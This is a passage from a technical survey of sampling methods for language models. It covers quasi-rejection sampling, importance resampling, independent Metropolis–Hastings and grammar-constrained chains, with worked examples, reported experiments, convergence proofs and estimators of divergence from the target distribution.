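Suppose a pilot of 100 candidates from the four-kind example contains 70 responses of kind A, 20 of B, 9 of C and 1 of D. The estimated acceptance rates are 65 percent at a cap of 2, 32 percent at 5 and 4.1 percent at 50. For a target rate of 10 percent, S is 155 and b is 1, so the cap is 155/9 = 17.2. Eikema instead interpolates between the entries of the list, and the result is similar when the entries are close together. Here, linear interpolation between 5 and 50 would give a cap of about 40 and an acceptance rate of less than 5 percent.

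The pilot estimates the acceptance rate much more reliably than the accuracy. Each candidate's chance of passing lies between 0 and 1, so rare texts with huge weights cannot distort the estimated rate much. Its standard error is at most √(A(1 − A)/N), or 3 percentage points for a 10 percent rate and 100 candidates. The accuracy estimate can be far off. For example, 37 percent of pilots contain no response of kind D. With such a pilot, we would choose a cap of about 15.7, which gives a true acceptance rate of 10.9 percent, close to what we wanted. But the largest weight in the pilot is 5, well below the cap, so the cap appears valid and the estimated TVD from the target is zero, while the true TVD is 0.15.

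The 2021 version of the method has an incremental procedure that needs no separate pilot. The sampler draws one random number u for each candidate and stores the ratio w(x)/u. A candidate passes the test at cap c exactly when w(x)/u is greater than c, so the sampler can use the stored ratio to test the candidate at any cap. To accept 10 percent of a batch, it keeps the candidates with the highest ratios. Eikema and colleagues raise the cap as larger weights appear, delete earlier outputs whose ratio falls below the new cap, and stop raising it when the acceptance rate would fall below a chosen minimum. Because the cap depends on the same candidates it selects, the outputs are not strictly independent, but this effect fades as the batch grows.

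### Biographies of scientists, half of them women

Eikema's thesis tests the method on a distributional constraint introduced by Khalifa and colleagues. The base model is GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, and it generates at most 40 tokens per biography. All biographies must be about scientists, and half must be about women. A word list identifies scientists, and the ratio of female to male pronouns identifies women. These tests are crude. For example, one sample output that passes as a scientist's biography describes a writer, translator and philosopher who specializes in the history of show business.

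Only 1.8 percent of the base model's biographies are about scientists, 7.5 percent are about women, and 0.14 percent are about female scientists. The proposal is a model that Khalifa and colleagues trained towards the target with the distributional policy gradient. It writes about scientists 69 percent of the time and about female scientists 19.6 percent of the time. Eikema used a million of its samples to estimate the results of quasi-rejection sampling at different caps:

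| Acceptance rate | Scientists | Women | TVD from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (proposal alone) | 69% | 27.3% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 44.2% | 0.37 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 48.4% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 49.5% | 0.01 |

At a 10 percent acceptance rate, the share of women is within 6 percentage points of its target and almost all the biographies are about scientists. Yet the TVD is still 0.37, so the controlled features improve much faster than the distribution as a whole. A user who cares only about these two features might accept this rate, but the biographies could still differ from the target distribution in length, topic or style.

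The 2021 version gave a TVD of 0.27 at the same acceptance rate, while the thesis gives 0.37 with an error bar of only 0.005. Small differences in the cap may explain part of the gap, but the estimates are probably less certain than the error bars suggest. The predicted shares of women and scientists are more reliable, because Eikema and colleagues ran the sampler to collect 50,000 outputs at each of the three lower acceptance rates, and the observed shares closely matched the predictions.

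### Is it cheaper than exact sampling?

The alternative is to draw candidates from the base model and apply exact rejection sampling. Half of the outputs have to be about female scientists, who appear in only 0.14 percent of the candidates. The sampler can't output more of these biographies than it draws, so its acceptance rate is at most

0.0014/0.5 = 0.28 percent

Eikema uses this limit for comparison, and other figures in his thesis show that exact sampling comes close to it. With Z at about 800 and a largest weight of 304,868, as given earlier, the acceptance rate is 0.26 percent. Exact sampling with a known cap therefore takes about 380 candidates per output.

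If a TVD of 0.1 is acceptable, quasi-rejection sampling can run at a 1 percent acceptance rate, which takes 100 candidates per output. Exact sampling takes nearly four times as many. At a rate of 0.1 percent, quasi-rejection sampling takes 1,000 candidates, more than twice as many as exact sampling, and is still approximate. Eikema emphasizes that this setting removes nearly all the bias, but exact sampling is the better choice when the base model is available. The two methods need the same number of candidates at a TVD somewhere between 0.02 and 0.07. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the proposal and to score each of its candidates with the base model.

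The same comparison is possible for three other requirements from the thesis. For each, the table gives two settings of quasi-rejection sampling, always with a proposal fine-tuned for the task. For biographies whose only requirement is that half are about women, the exact rate is 0.075/0.5, or 15 percent. For the two word filters, the exact rate is the share of base-model texts that contain the word.

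| Requirement | Exact rejection from the base model | Quasi-rejection, lower cap | Quasi-rejection, higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half women | 15% accepted | about 10%, TVD 0.02 | 1%, TVD 0.0006 |
| Contains "amazing" | 0.25% | 0.8%, TVD 0.04 | 0.12%, TVD 0.01 |
| Scientists, half women | 0.26% | 0.7%, TVD 0.07 | 0.13%, TVD 0.02 |
| Contains "Wikileaks" | 0.015% | 0.85%, TVD 0.07 | 0.08%, TVD 0.01 |

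The advantage of quasi-rejection sampling depends on how rare the required texts are in the base model. For the share of women alone, exact sampling is faster and more accurate than either setting. For "amazing" and the scientists, quasi-rejection sampling needs fewer candidates only if an error of a few hundredths is acceptable. For "Wikileaks", the rarest requirement, it is more efficient at both settings. Exact sampling is possible in these experiments only because the base model's weights have a known maximum. If they had none, or if the base model almost never produced an acceptable text, an approximate sampler might be the only practical choice.

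### Texts that stay too rare

A text whose weight is above the cap is sampled 1/A times as often as under the proposal, no matter how far above the cap its weight is. The remaining error therefore falls on the texts that the proposal undersamples most, which are often the reason for using a sampler.

In the biography experiment, the fine-tuned proposal generates too few biographies of female scientists, and the share of women in the output is below 50 percent at every acceptance rate. The sampler reduces the proposal's bias but does not reverse it. Unlike random errors, this bias does not cancel over many outputs, so collecting more samples at the same cap cannot reduce it.

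A higher cap can help only if the budget allows enough candidates. If some kind of text must be 10,000 times as frequent in the target as in the proposal, no accept-or-reject rule can reach that frequency with fewer than 10,000 candidates per output. This may be why the paraphrases of the Doctor Who question stayed so far from their target, although the truncated proposal could also have excluded part of the target. In both cases, the remedy is a better proposal.

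### One cap per prompt

*disco* (Kruszewski et al., 2023) implements quasi-rejection sampling in a Python toolkit that also handles models with an input, such as a document to summarize. The target changes with the input, so the same cap can have very different effects from one input to another.

Take again a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with τ = 0.1 and the base model as proposal. The weights are 1 and about 22,000. With a cap of 1,000 for every question, the results depend on how often the base model answers correctly:

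| Base model's success rate | Acceptance rate | Correct in the output | Correct in the target | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 91% | 99.6% | 0.09 |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 9% | 69% | 0.60 |

The cap that is almost perfect for easy questions fails on hard ones. Fixing the acceptance rate instead of the cap makes the amount of computation predictable, but accuracy still varies between questions. At a 10 percent acceptance rate, only 10 percent of the outputs for the question with a 1 percent success rate would be correct, because the sampler can make correct answers at most ten times as frequent.

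Setting the cap separately for each prompt requires a pilot batch for each prompt. This adds little computation for someone who wants thousands of outputs from one prompt. But a chat system usually needs a single response, and a pilot of 100 candidates would then take ten times as much computation as the ten candidates the sampler goes on to use. The system could select its response from the pilot candidates, but it would then be choosing from a fixed batch, which importance resampling does without a cap.

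## Importance resampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings

Quasi-rejection sampling requires a cap and draws a variable number of candidates per output. A system that answers one prompt at a time often generates a fixed number N of candidates in parallel and must return one of them. Importance resampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings both choose that candidate using only the importance weights, without a cap.

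### Two ways to pick from a batch

Importance resampling has two steps:

1. Draw N texts from the proposal q and compute their weights w(x).
2. Return one of them, choosing each text with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all N weights.

Independent Metropolis–Hastings goes through the same N texts one at a time:

1. Take the first candidate as the current text.
2. For each later candidate, replace the current text with probability min(1, w(new)/w(current)).
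3. After the last candidate, return the current text.

The sequence of current texts is a Markov chain, because each text depends only on the one before it and on fresh randomness. The sampler is called "independent" because its candidates don't depend on the current text. Other Metropolis–Hastings samplers propose edited versions of the current text.

Both algorithms use only ratios of the weights Z·p(x)/q(x), so the unknown partition function Z cancels. For a reward tilt with the base model as proposal, importance resampling picks one of the sampled responses with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/τ), which is why it is also called soft best-of-n. Independent Metropolis–Hastings always accepts a proposed response with a higher reward than the current one, and accepts one with a lower reward with probability exp((r(new) − r(current))/τ).

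The chain applies the same test as quasi-rejection sampling, with the weight of the current text as the cap. In the four-kind example, if the current text is of kind A (weight 1), every candidate passes. If it is of kind D (weight 50), 4.1 percent of candidates pass, so the chain keeps a text of kind D for about 24 steps on average.

Suppose there are two candidates, one A and one D, to compare the algorithms. Resampling returns the D with probability 50/51, or 98 percent. The chain always returns the D if it comes second and returns it with probability 49/50 if it comes first, which averages to 99 percent. Over all possible pairs, kind D makes up 1.96 percent of the chain's outputs and 1.93 percent of the outputs from resampling. No rule for choosing between the two candidates could exceed 1.99 percent, because only 1.99 percent of pairs contain a D. The target share is 24.4 percent, so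 with two candidates the scarcity of D in the batch matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

### Why the chain approaches the target

Suppose that the current text already follows the target p. The probability that it is x and that the chain then moves to a different text y is

p(x) · q(y) · min(1, w(y)/w(x)) = q(x) · q(y) · min(w(x), w(y))/Z

The right-hand side is symmetric in x and y, so moves from x to y are as frequent as moves from y to x. Every text therefore gains as much probability as it loses, and the distribution remains p.

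The chain starts from the proposal, however, so we also need to know how quickly it gets to p. Whatever the current text is, the chain moves to y with probability at least

q(y) · w(y)/w_max = p(y)/R

where w_max is the largest weight and R is the maximum ratio p(x)/q(x). We can therefore think of each step as a biased coin toss. With probability 1/R, the chain draws a new text directly from the target. Otherwise it makes some other move that leaves the target unchanged. After n steps, the TVD is at most (1 − 1/R)ⁿ times its initial value.

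In the four-kind example R is 24.4, so each step multiplies the bound by 0.959, and the bound falls to 1 percent of its initial value after about 110 steps. Exact rejection sampling needs only 24.4 candidates on average, but it requires the largest weight. The chain can be run without that weight, although the guarantee still requires R. For the two Poisson distributions from the first section, R is infinite and the bound is useless.

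The example is small enough that we can calculate the actual results. For the chain, the share of kind D after N candidates is 0.244 × (1 − 0.959ᴺ).

| Candidates N | Kind D, chain | Kind D, resampling | Batches with a D | TVD, chain | TVD, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.96% | 1.93% | 1.99% | 0.293 | 0.305 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 7.5% | 9.6% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
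| 24 | 15.5% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 24.0% | 20.5% | 63.4% | 0.004 | 0.04 |

With 100 candidates, the chain is about ten times as close to the target as resampling, which has the bias of self-normalized estimates described earlier. The chain's distance from the target shrinks geometrically, while the distance for resampling shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N and is still about 0.004 with 1,000 candidates.

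### The chain is never further away

The October 2026 paper by Kurennoy and colleagues proves that, for every number of candidates N and every f-divergence, the chain's output distribution is at least as close to the target as that of resampling. If the proposal differs from the target and N is at least 2, the chain is strictly closer in TVD and in both directions of KL divergence. The two algorithms use the same candidates and weights, so the improvement requires no extra model calls.

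Kurennoy and colleagues begin the proof by showing that the chain has exactly the same output distribution as a simpler rule, which draws a separate random number u between 0 and 1 for each candidate and returns the candidate with the highest ratio w/u. The incremental version of quasi-rejection sampling stores the same ratios, so the candidate with the highest stored ratio is the chain's output. Several machines can also process separate batches and report only their top candidates, since the highest ratio among these is the highest overall.

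Resampling can be described similarly, as returning the candidate with the highest ratio w/e, where e = −log(1 − u). For small u, e is almost equal to u, but it grows without limit as u approaches 1, so resampling penalizes a large u more heavily than the chain does. If both rules use the same random numbers but pick different texts, the chain's pick must have the larger u. Since it also has the higher w/u, it must have the larger weight.

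It remains to show that favoring heavier texts doesn't increase the error. Both methods select texts using only their weights, so texts with equal weights keep their correct relative proportions, and the only error is in the total probability given to each weight. The ratio of the chain's output probability to the target probability falls as the weight rises, so light texts are too common and heavy ones too rare. Resampling's output distribution is the chain's with some probability moved from heavier to lighter texts, which worsens this imbalance. Because f-divergences are convex, this move can't reduce any f-divergence from the target.

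As with quasi-rejection sampling, the theorem applies to the distribution as a whole, not to each part of it. With two candidates in the four-kind example, kind B makes up 25.7 percent of the chain's outputs and 23.7 percent of the resampling outputs, compared with a target of 19.5 percent. Resampling is therefore closer to the target for kind B, although it is further away overall.

The paper also shows that this convergence rate is the best possible in the worst case. Among all problems with a maximum ratio of at most R, the chain's largest TVD is (1 − 1/R)ᴺ, and no rule that returns one of N proposal samples has a lower worst case, even with complete knowledge of both distributions. In the hardest problems, almost all of the target's probability lies in a set of texts that the proposal samples with probability 1/R. All N samples miss this set with probability (1 − 1/R)ᴺ, and any selection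 rule must then return a text outside it.

### Rules that do better, and chains that do worse

The theorem compares the chain only with ordinary resampling. A second example shows what other rules can do. Suppose that the proposal generates two kinds of text equally often and that the heavy kind has twice the weight of the light kind. The heavy kind's target share is then two thirds. With two candidates, the rules produce these shares:

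| Rule | Share of the heavy kind |
|---|---|
| Resampling | 58.3% |
| Chain | 62.5% |
| Resampling with squared weights | 65.0% |
| Rule designed with knowledge of Z | 66.7% |

Squaring the weights gives a lower error than the chain here. But Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for TVD, KL and chi-squared, any rule that uses only the weights and has a lower error than the chain on one problem must have a higher error on another. Squaring the weights changes the target distribution, so with many candidates the heavy kind's share would overshoot and approach 80 percent. The last rule also uses Z, which determines how common each kind is, and its output is exact because it chooses the heavy text from a mixed pair with probability 5/6.

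The comparison also assumes that the chain starts with an ordinary proposal sample and that its length doesn't depend on the texts it visits. Starting with the output of greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, puts the chain further from the target at first. The chain still converges, but the theorem no longer applies. Deciding when to stop based on the texts can be worse. Suppose that in the two-kind example the chain makes no steps if its first text is light and one step if it is heavy. The heavy kind's share is then 37.5 percent, which is further from two thirds than the proposal's 50 percent.

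Splitting the budget into blocks doesn't help either. For instance, a sampler could draw several candidates at each step, choose one by weight, and then accept or reject it. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the simple chain gets at least as close to the target distribution as any fixed schedule of such blocks with the same total budget. The theorem does not cover methods that reweight unfinished texts during generation.

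### Experiments with combined policies

Kurennoy and colleagues tested the theorem on combinations of several policies, using the step-by-step decoder described earlier as the proposal. In the first experiment, three artificial policies generated responses of 3 to 10 tokens from a four-token vocabulary. There were few enough possible responses to compute every output distribution without sampling error.

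A single chain step, which uses two candidates, reduced the average KL divergence by 70 to 95 percent across the five settings. In the standard setting, the divergence fell from 0.154 nats to 0.022 after one step and 0.0003 after five. Convergence was slower with very uneven policies, where the divergence fell from 0.603 nats to 0.181 after one step and 0.009 after eight. In three of the settings, the chain with 9 candidates was closer to the target than resampling with 51.

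They also compared the methods with sequential Monte Carlo and replica exchange (which runs chains for several intermediate targets and swaps their states), using equal computation on 23 instances. The simple chain had the lowest estimated distance from the target on 17 of them. An adaptive form of sequential Monte Carlo beat it on one instance with uneven policies. Returning the highest-weight candidate, the counterpart of best-of-N, sometimes gave a distribution further from the target than the uncorrected decoder's.

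For a test on real models, they trained two versions of Gemma-4-E2B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version was trained for accuracy and the other for brevity. They first listed all continuations of up to four tokens for 50 questions, keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each step. Halfway through an answer, the decoder's average divergence from the target was 0.0013 nats. With two candidates, the chain removed 96.8 percent of this divergence and resampling removed 76.0 percent. The relative difference is large, but the divergence was already so small that either correction would be hard to notice in the output.

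Nobody can compute the output distributions over full answers to the 1,319 test questions, so Kurennoy and colleagues estimated a lower bound on how much the correction reduces the divergence. The bound is the logarithm of a batch's average weight minus the average logarithm of its weights. With 17 candidates, it averaged 0.74 to 1.64 nats, depending on how the two policies were weighted. The bound is the same for the chain and for resampling, so it can't show which gets closer to the target distribution.

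Using three candidates raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points over the uncorrected decoder and shortened the answers by 11 to 26 tokens. Using 17 raised accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The chain and resampling differed by no more than 0.14 points, well within the uncertainty. The theorem is a good reason to prefer the chain when the budget is the same, but the choice hardly matters for this task. A majority vote over the same 17 answers was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than the chain, so it is the better option when only accuracy matters, though its answers were longer.

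A second task combined a helpful and a harmless policy. The correction made the responses more harmless and less helpful according to two reward models, and the weighted sum of the scores fell in two of three settings. The theory concerns reward minus a KL penalty, so a lower reward doesn't contradict it.

### How fast soft best-of-n converges

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, give a guarantee for resampling that holds for any number of candidates. Let s_N be the output distribution. Then

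KL(p‖s_N) ≤ log(1 + χ²/N)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between target and proposal. To see where it comes from, consider a batch that contains a particular text x. Its average weight has the expected value w(x)/N + Z(N − 1)/N. Jensen's inequality then gives

s_N(x) ≥ P(x) / (w(x)/N + Z(N − 1)/N)

so p(x)/s_N(x) is at most 1 + (w(x)/Z − 1)/N. The average of w(x)/Z under the target is 1 + χ², and applying Jensen's inequality once more, to the logarithm, gives the bound.

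For rewards between 0 and 1, χ² is at most sinh²(1/(2τ)). This bound is 0.27 at τ = 1 but about 5,500 at τ = 0.1, so a strong tilt may need tens of thousands of candidates before the guarantee is useful. With 100 candidates, the guarantee ensures a divergence of at most 0.1 nats only if τ is at least 0.27.

Verdun and colleagues also show that if rewards are never negative, the expected reward falls short of the target's by at most the fraction (R − 1)/(R − 1 + N). In the four-kind example with 100 candidates, this bound is 19 percent, and the actual shortfall is about 9 percent.

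Since log(1 + χ²/N) is close to χ²/N for large N, the divergence falls at least as fast as 1/N. Verdun and colleagues claim that it can't fall faster in general, but Kurennoy and colleagues refute this with an example taken from the same paper. It is the two-kind example above, with equal proposal probabilities and weights of 1 and 2. For large N, the heavy kind's share of the output is

2/3 − 4/(27N)

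plus smaller terms. KL divergence grows with the square of a small error in the probabilities, so here it is about 4/(81N²). With ten candidates this gives 0.0005 nats, compared with a limit of 0.011 from the bound. The original analysis had treated a term of order 1/N as if it were of order 1/N². The error affects only the claim that the rate is the best possible, and the upper bound is still valid.

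The upper bound applies to any batch size and any target with a finite χ², while the 1/N² rate applies once batches are large enough that their average weight barely varies. In the four-kind example with 100 candidates, the actual divergence is about 0.005 nats and the bound is 0.057.

Another of Kurennoy and colleagues' theorems, which also has a 1/N² term, keeps N fixed and lets the policies become more alike. Let δ measure how far apart the policies are. The uncorrected decoder's divergence from the target is proportional to δ⁴. Resampling divides this divergence by N², while the chain makes it proportional to δ⁴ᴺ. Halving δ therefore reduces the divergence by a factor of 16 for resampling with any number of candidates, and by a factor of 4,096 for a chain with three. This fits the GSM8K continuations, where the policies were close and the chain with 3 candidates beat resampling with 9.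 The theorem assumes a fixed response length. Small disagreements between the policies add up over a long response, and Kurennoy and colleagues cover that case in a separate theorem on the critical budget, explained in the section on cost.

### Burn-in, thinning and restarting

So far each run has returned a single text. To get thousands, we can let one chain continue and record its states, but the first states are too close to the proposal and neighboring states are often identical. Burn-in discards the early states, and thinning keeps only, say, every tenth state so that the recorded texts are less alike. Alternatively, we can restart the chain for every output, which makes the outputs independent.

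In the four-kind example, about 45 percent of the steps of a long chain repeat the previous text. Repeats are most common among the texts with the largest weights, because the chain raises their frequency by staying on them for longer. In 1,000 steps, it spends about 244 on kind D but visits only about ten different texts of that kind. Thinning to every tenth state still leaves many of these repeats, because a text of kind D has a 66 percent chance of remaining in place ten steps later.

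Restarting the chain for each output removes the repeats but brings back the bias. With ten candidates per output, restarted chains return kind D 8.3 percent of the time, while the correct proportion is 24.4 percent. A continuing chain, also with ten candidates per recorded text, returns kind D in close to the correct proportion after burn-in. The continuing chain is better for estimating averages, and restarted chains are better for collecting varied texts. For averages alone, Eikema and colleagues recommend importance weighting instead, because it is simpler and often comes with usable error estimates.

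The chain is guaranteed to converge to the target eventually, but it is hard to tell how long burn-in should last because R is usually unknown and the output doesn't clearly show when the chain has converged. In the four-kind example, a chain that has not yet sampled a D settles into a stable mixture of A, B and C that looks like convergence.

### The contest with quasi-rejection sampling

Quasi-rejection sampling returns independent texts, so the fair comparison is with restarted chains. For the same average number of candidates, quasi-rejection sampling is at least as close to the target as the chain in every f-divergence. This follows from the argument in the previous section, which relied only on the fact that at an acceptance rate A, no text can be more than 1/A times as frequent as in the proposal. Any rule that picks one of N candidates, including a restarted chain, can make a text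 at most N times as frequent, which is the same limit as for quasi-rejection sampling at an acceptance rate of 1/N.

In the four-kind example, with ten candidates per output, rejection sampling has a TVD of 0.14 and the restarted chain has a TVD of 0.16. The gap widens at 24.4 candidates, where rejection sampling is exact and the chain's TVD is still 0.09. The chain's advantages are that it needs no cap and uses a fixed number of candidates per output, while rejection sampling fixes only the average.

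Eikema and colleagues compared the samplers on biographies of scientists, half of them women, with the same fine-tuned proposal. At a 10 percent acceptance rate, 58 percent of the texts from a continuing chain were distinct, compared with 100 percent from restarted chains. They prefer quasi-rejection sampling because its outputs are more diverse and its distance from the target can be estimated.

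They also tested chains that propose small edits to the current text, the more traditional kind of Metropolis–Hastings. At similar efficiency, these chains did much worse than the methods that generate whole texts. They didn't satisfy the constraints reliably, and their texts were less fluent and less varied. A likely reason is that each edit has to produce an acceptable text. Changing a politician's biography into a scientist's one word at a time produces many intermediate sentences that are very improbable under the base model, and the chain rarely accepts them.

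### When the exact target is the wrong one

A sampler can get closer to its target distribution and still produce worse text. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) uses independent Metropolis–Hastings to correct top-k and top-p sampling, which, like masking, distort the relative probabilities of whole texts by rescaling the remaining tokens' probabilities at every step. The paper's global version removes the same unlikely tokens but keeps the base model's relative probabilities for texts that remain possible. Ordinary top-k or top-p sampling is the proposal, and a text's weight is the product of the shares of probability kept at each step.

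They generated text without a prompt from four Pythia models, open-weight models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each chain made 500 steps, and 200 restarted chains supplied the texts for each setting. To judge quality, they used MAUVE, an automatic score between 0 and 1 that measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing. The table shows results for the largest model:

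| Setting | Ordinary sampling | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 100 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Top-k, k = 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The global version did not improve quality. In most settings it scored lower, and its texts were shorter, more repetitive and less coherent. The weights explain much of this. If the filter keeps 90 percent of the probability at every step, a 20-token text has about 4,600 times the weight of a 100-token text, so the correction favors short texts. It also favors repetitive texts, because once a model starts repeating itself, a few tokens have nearly all the probability, the filter removes almost nothing, and the weight stops falling. Such texts are less likely when the probabilities are rescaled at every step.

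Gareev and colleagues conclude that the distortion may be a useful feature of ordinary decoding. Their evidence comes from small models and automatic scores, without human judges. The scores barely changed after about 100 steps, but this is weak evidence of convergence, because a chain can also look stable before it finds the texts with the largest importance weights. Still, the scores changed considerably within the first ten steps. The result is a reason to choose the target carefully, because the base model's probabilities don't measure quality and a more accurate sampler reproduces their faults more closely.

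### Chains that regenerate part of a text

For constraints such as a grammar, the case for the exact target is stronger, because the user wants the model's ordinary distribution over valid texts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* uses grammar masking to generate both the first text and every later proposal, so every state of the chain is valid. It compares three proposals. Restart generates a completely new text, which makes the method independent Metropolis–Hastings. The acceptance test makes this a different algorithm from importance resampling, although the paper equates the two. Uniform picks a random position in the current text, keeps everything before it and regenerates the rest. Priority works like Uniform but is more likely to cut where the model was uncertain about the next token.

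When a proposal depends on the current text, the acceptance rule has to account for how easily each text leads to the other. Let q(y | x) be the probability of proposing y when the current text is x. The chain then moves from x to y with probability

min(1, P(y)·q(x | y) / (P(x)·q(y | x)))

Here too, Z cancels. The chain converges to the target as long as there is always some chance of regenerating the whole text.

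The five-bit example from the first section shows why that chance matters. Masking produces 00000 far too often, in 50 percent of samples. With Restart, ten candidates reduce this to 5.9 percent, almost exactly the right value. Uniform saves tokens by keeping a prefix, but it also keeps any mistake in that prefix. A chain at 00000 can leave that string only by discarding all of it, because the grammar allows only zeros after a first 0.

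The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing, with chains of up to ten steps. Compared with masking, ten steps reduced the estimated KL divergence on average by a factor of 5.1 for Restart, 2.4 for Priority and 2.1 for Uniform. These estimates are rough because they come from 100 outputs per method and compare only the texts that appeared. But the ranking agrees with Eikema and colleagues' finding that fresh texts work better than local changes when the proposal is good.

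The ranking reversed on a practical task. The 2025 paper used the samplers to write 100 starting inputs for a program that searches for software bugs, and measured the share of the tested software's branches that the search reached in an hour. With ten steps, Priority had the best coverage, at 33.7 percent for the database SQLite and 12.8 percent for an XML library, compared with 28.3 and 10.7 percent for Masking. Restart was closer to the target distribution but covered slightly less code than Priority, perhaps because several variants of the same file help test how a program handles small differences. The differences among the three chains were small, and the tests covered one model and two programs. The samplers in the section on fine-tuning that target the base model's distribution raised to a power also regenerate the ends of texts.

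## Measuring the distance between samples and target

In the four-kind example, we know every probability, so we can calculate how far each sampler's output is from the target. With real text, we have to estimate this distance. TVD and KL divergence compare the target probability p(x) with s(x), the probability that the sampler outputs the text x. We can't estimate s(x) by counting outputs, because ten thousand long texts will usually all be different, and a text that appeared once could have a probability of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. We therefore need a formula for s(x), and only some samplers have one.

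### Samplers with a known output distribution

For a language model, s(x) is the product of its token probabilities. For a filter, s(x) is the proposal's probability divided by the pass rate. For quasi-rejection sampling, s(x) is min(P(x), c·q(x))/Z_c. The pass rate and Z_c are easy to estimate because they are averages over candidates.

A Markov chain that edits its current text has no such formula. A vast number of edit sequences can lead to the same text, and s(x) is the sum of their probabilities. Eikema notes that one could calculate s(x) by repeatedly multiplying by the chain's transition matrix, but this matrix has a row and a column for every possible text.

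The calculation is feasible for the two Poisson distributions with means 11 and 10 because counts of 50 and above are rare enough to ignore. With about five candidates per output, Eikema found that a restarted independent chain had 2,240 times the TVD of quasi-rejection sampling and 360 times the KL divergence. A chain that moved up or down by one did even worse. The gap is so wide partly because the problem is easy for quasi-rejection sampling. At a cap of 5, only counts of 28 and above, about 0.001 percent of the target, have weights over the cap.

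Restarted independent chains are a partial exception to the rule that chains have no formula. Their outputs follow the same distribution as the rule from the previous section that returns the candidate with the highest ratio w/u. A candidate's ratio exceeds t with probability A(t), the acceptance rate of quasi-rejection sampling at a cap of t. The chain therefore outputs x with probability

s(x) = N · q(x) · ∫₀¹ (1 − A(w(x)/u))ᴺ⁻¹ du

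With two candidates, this gives 1.96 percent for kind D, the same as the direct calculation. We can estimate A from a pool of candidates, but the pool has to be much larger than N because raising A to a power magnifies small errors in it. Kurennoy and colleagues had at most 17 candidates per mathematics question, which is far too few for this.

### Estimates from one pool of candidates

To estimate a distance, we rewrite its sum over all texts as an average over candidates from the proposal:

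TVD(p, s) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − s(x)| = ½ E_q |p(x)/q(x) − s(x)/q(x)|

For quasi-rejection sampling, p(x)/q(x) is w(x)/Z and s(x)/q(x) is min(w(x), c)/Z_c. Replacing the average by a pool of N candidates gives

TVD ≈ (1/2N) Σᵢ |wᵢ/Ẑ − min(wᵢ, c)/Ẑ_c|

For KL divergence, we first separate the constants from the scores:

KL(p‖s) = log(Z_c/Z) + Σₓ p(x) log(w(x)/min(w(x), c))

The logarithm in the sum is zero for every text at or below the cap. Turning the sum into an average over the pool gives

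KL(p‖s) ≈ log(Ẑ_c/Ẑ) + (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ/Ẑ) log(wᵢ/min(wᵢ, c))

The same steps work for any f-divergence and any sampler whose output probability we know up to a constant. If s(x) = S(x)/Z_S, then

D_f ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ S(xᵢ)/(Ẑ_S·q(xᵢ)) · f(Ẑ_S·P(xᵢ) / (Ẑ·S(xᵢ)))

These formulas use candidates from the proposal, so we can estimate the distance at any cap without running the sampler.

A pool of 100 candidates from the four-kind example might contain 70 responses of kind A, 20 of B, 9 of C and 1 of D. At a cap of 5, Ẑ is 2.05 and Ẑ_c is 1.60. Kind D contributes 0.01 × |24.4 − 3.1| = 0.21 to the sum of absolute differences, and the other three kinds together contribute another 0.21. The estimated TVD is half this sum, or 0.21. The KL estimate is log(1.60/2.05) + 0.244 × log 10 = 0.31 nats. Both estimates match the true values because this pool has the kinds in exactly the right proportions.

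If the constants come from the same pool, each estimate is the exact distance between the pool weighted by w and the pool weighted by min(w, c). Texts outside the pool can't affect the estimate.

### How far off the estimates can be

Eikema tested the estimators on the Poisson pair, where he could compute the true distances. He used a cap of 2 and pools of 100 to 1,000,000 samples, and repeated each estimate 1,000 times. Even with 100 samples, the estimates had tiny bias and small spread, and both shrank quickly with larger pools.

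This test is much easier than most text problems. The chi-squared divergence between the two Poisson distributions is about 0.1, compared with 5.84 in the four-kind example. The true TVD at a cap of 2 is about 0.0035, so an estimate can have a large relative error but a small absolute error. Counts above the cap make up 1.4 percent of the proposal, so about a quarter of pools of 100 contain none of them and give an estimate of exactly zero.

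When the distance is large, its estimate can vary widely from one pool to another. In the four-kind example, with a cap of 5 and 100 candidates, the true TVD is 0.21. The estimate is 0 if the pool contains no response of kind D, which happens 37 percent of the time. It is about 0.21 with one such response and 0.33 with two.

For real text, Eikema calculated error bars with the bootstrap, which draws new pools at random from the existing one and measures how much the estimate varies. With a million samples and the "amazing" filter, the estimated TVD was 0.04 ± 0.008 at one cap and 0.01 ± 0.007 at a higher one, so the smallest distances are still very uncertain. The error bars may also be too narrow, because the bootstrap only reuses texts already in the pool. Eikema and colleagues had earlier used a stronger test for the scientist biographies, measuring the variation between ten separately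 drawn pools of a million samples each.

### Lower bounds from feature frequencies

Without a formula for s(x), we can still compare how often a feature occurs in the sampler's output and in the target. If 40 percent of the output contains a line break and the target share is 10 percent, the TVD is at least 0.3, because TVD is the largest difference in probability over all possible events.

The data-processing inequality extends this to any f-divergence. If we sort all texts into a few bins and compare only the bins' total probabilities, the divergence between the two histograms is a lower bound on the divergence between the full distributions. It can be smaller because texts that are too common can cancel texts that are too rare in the same bin.

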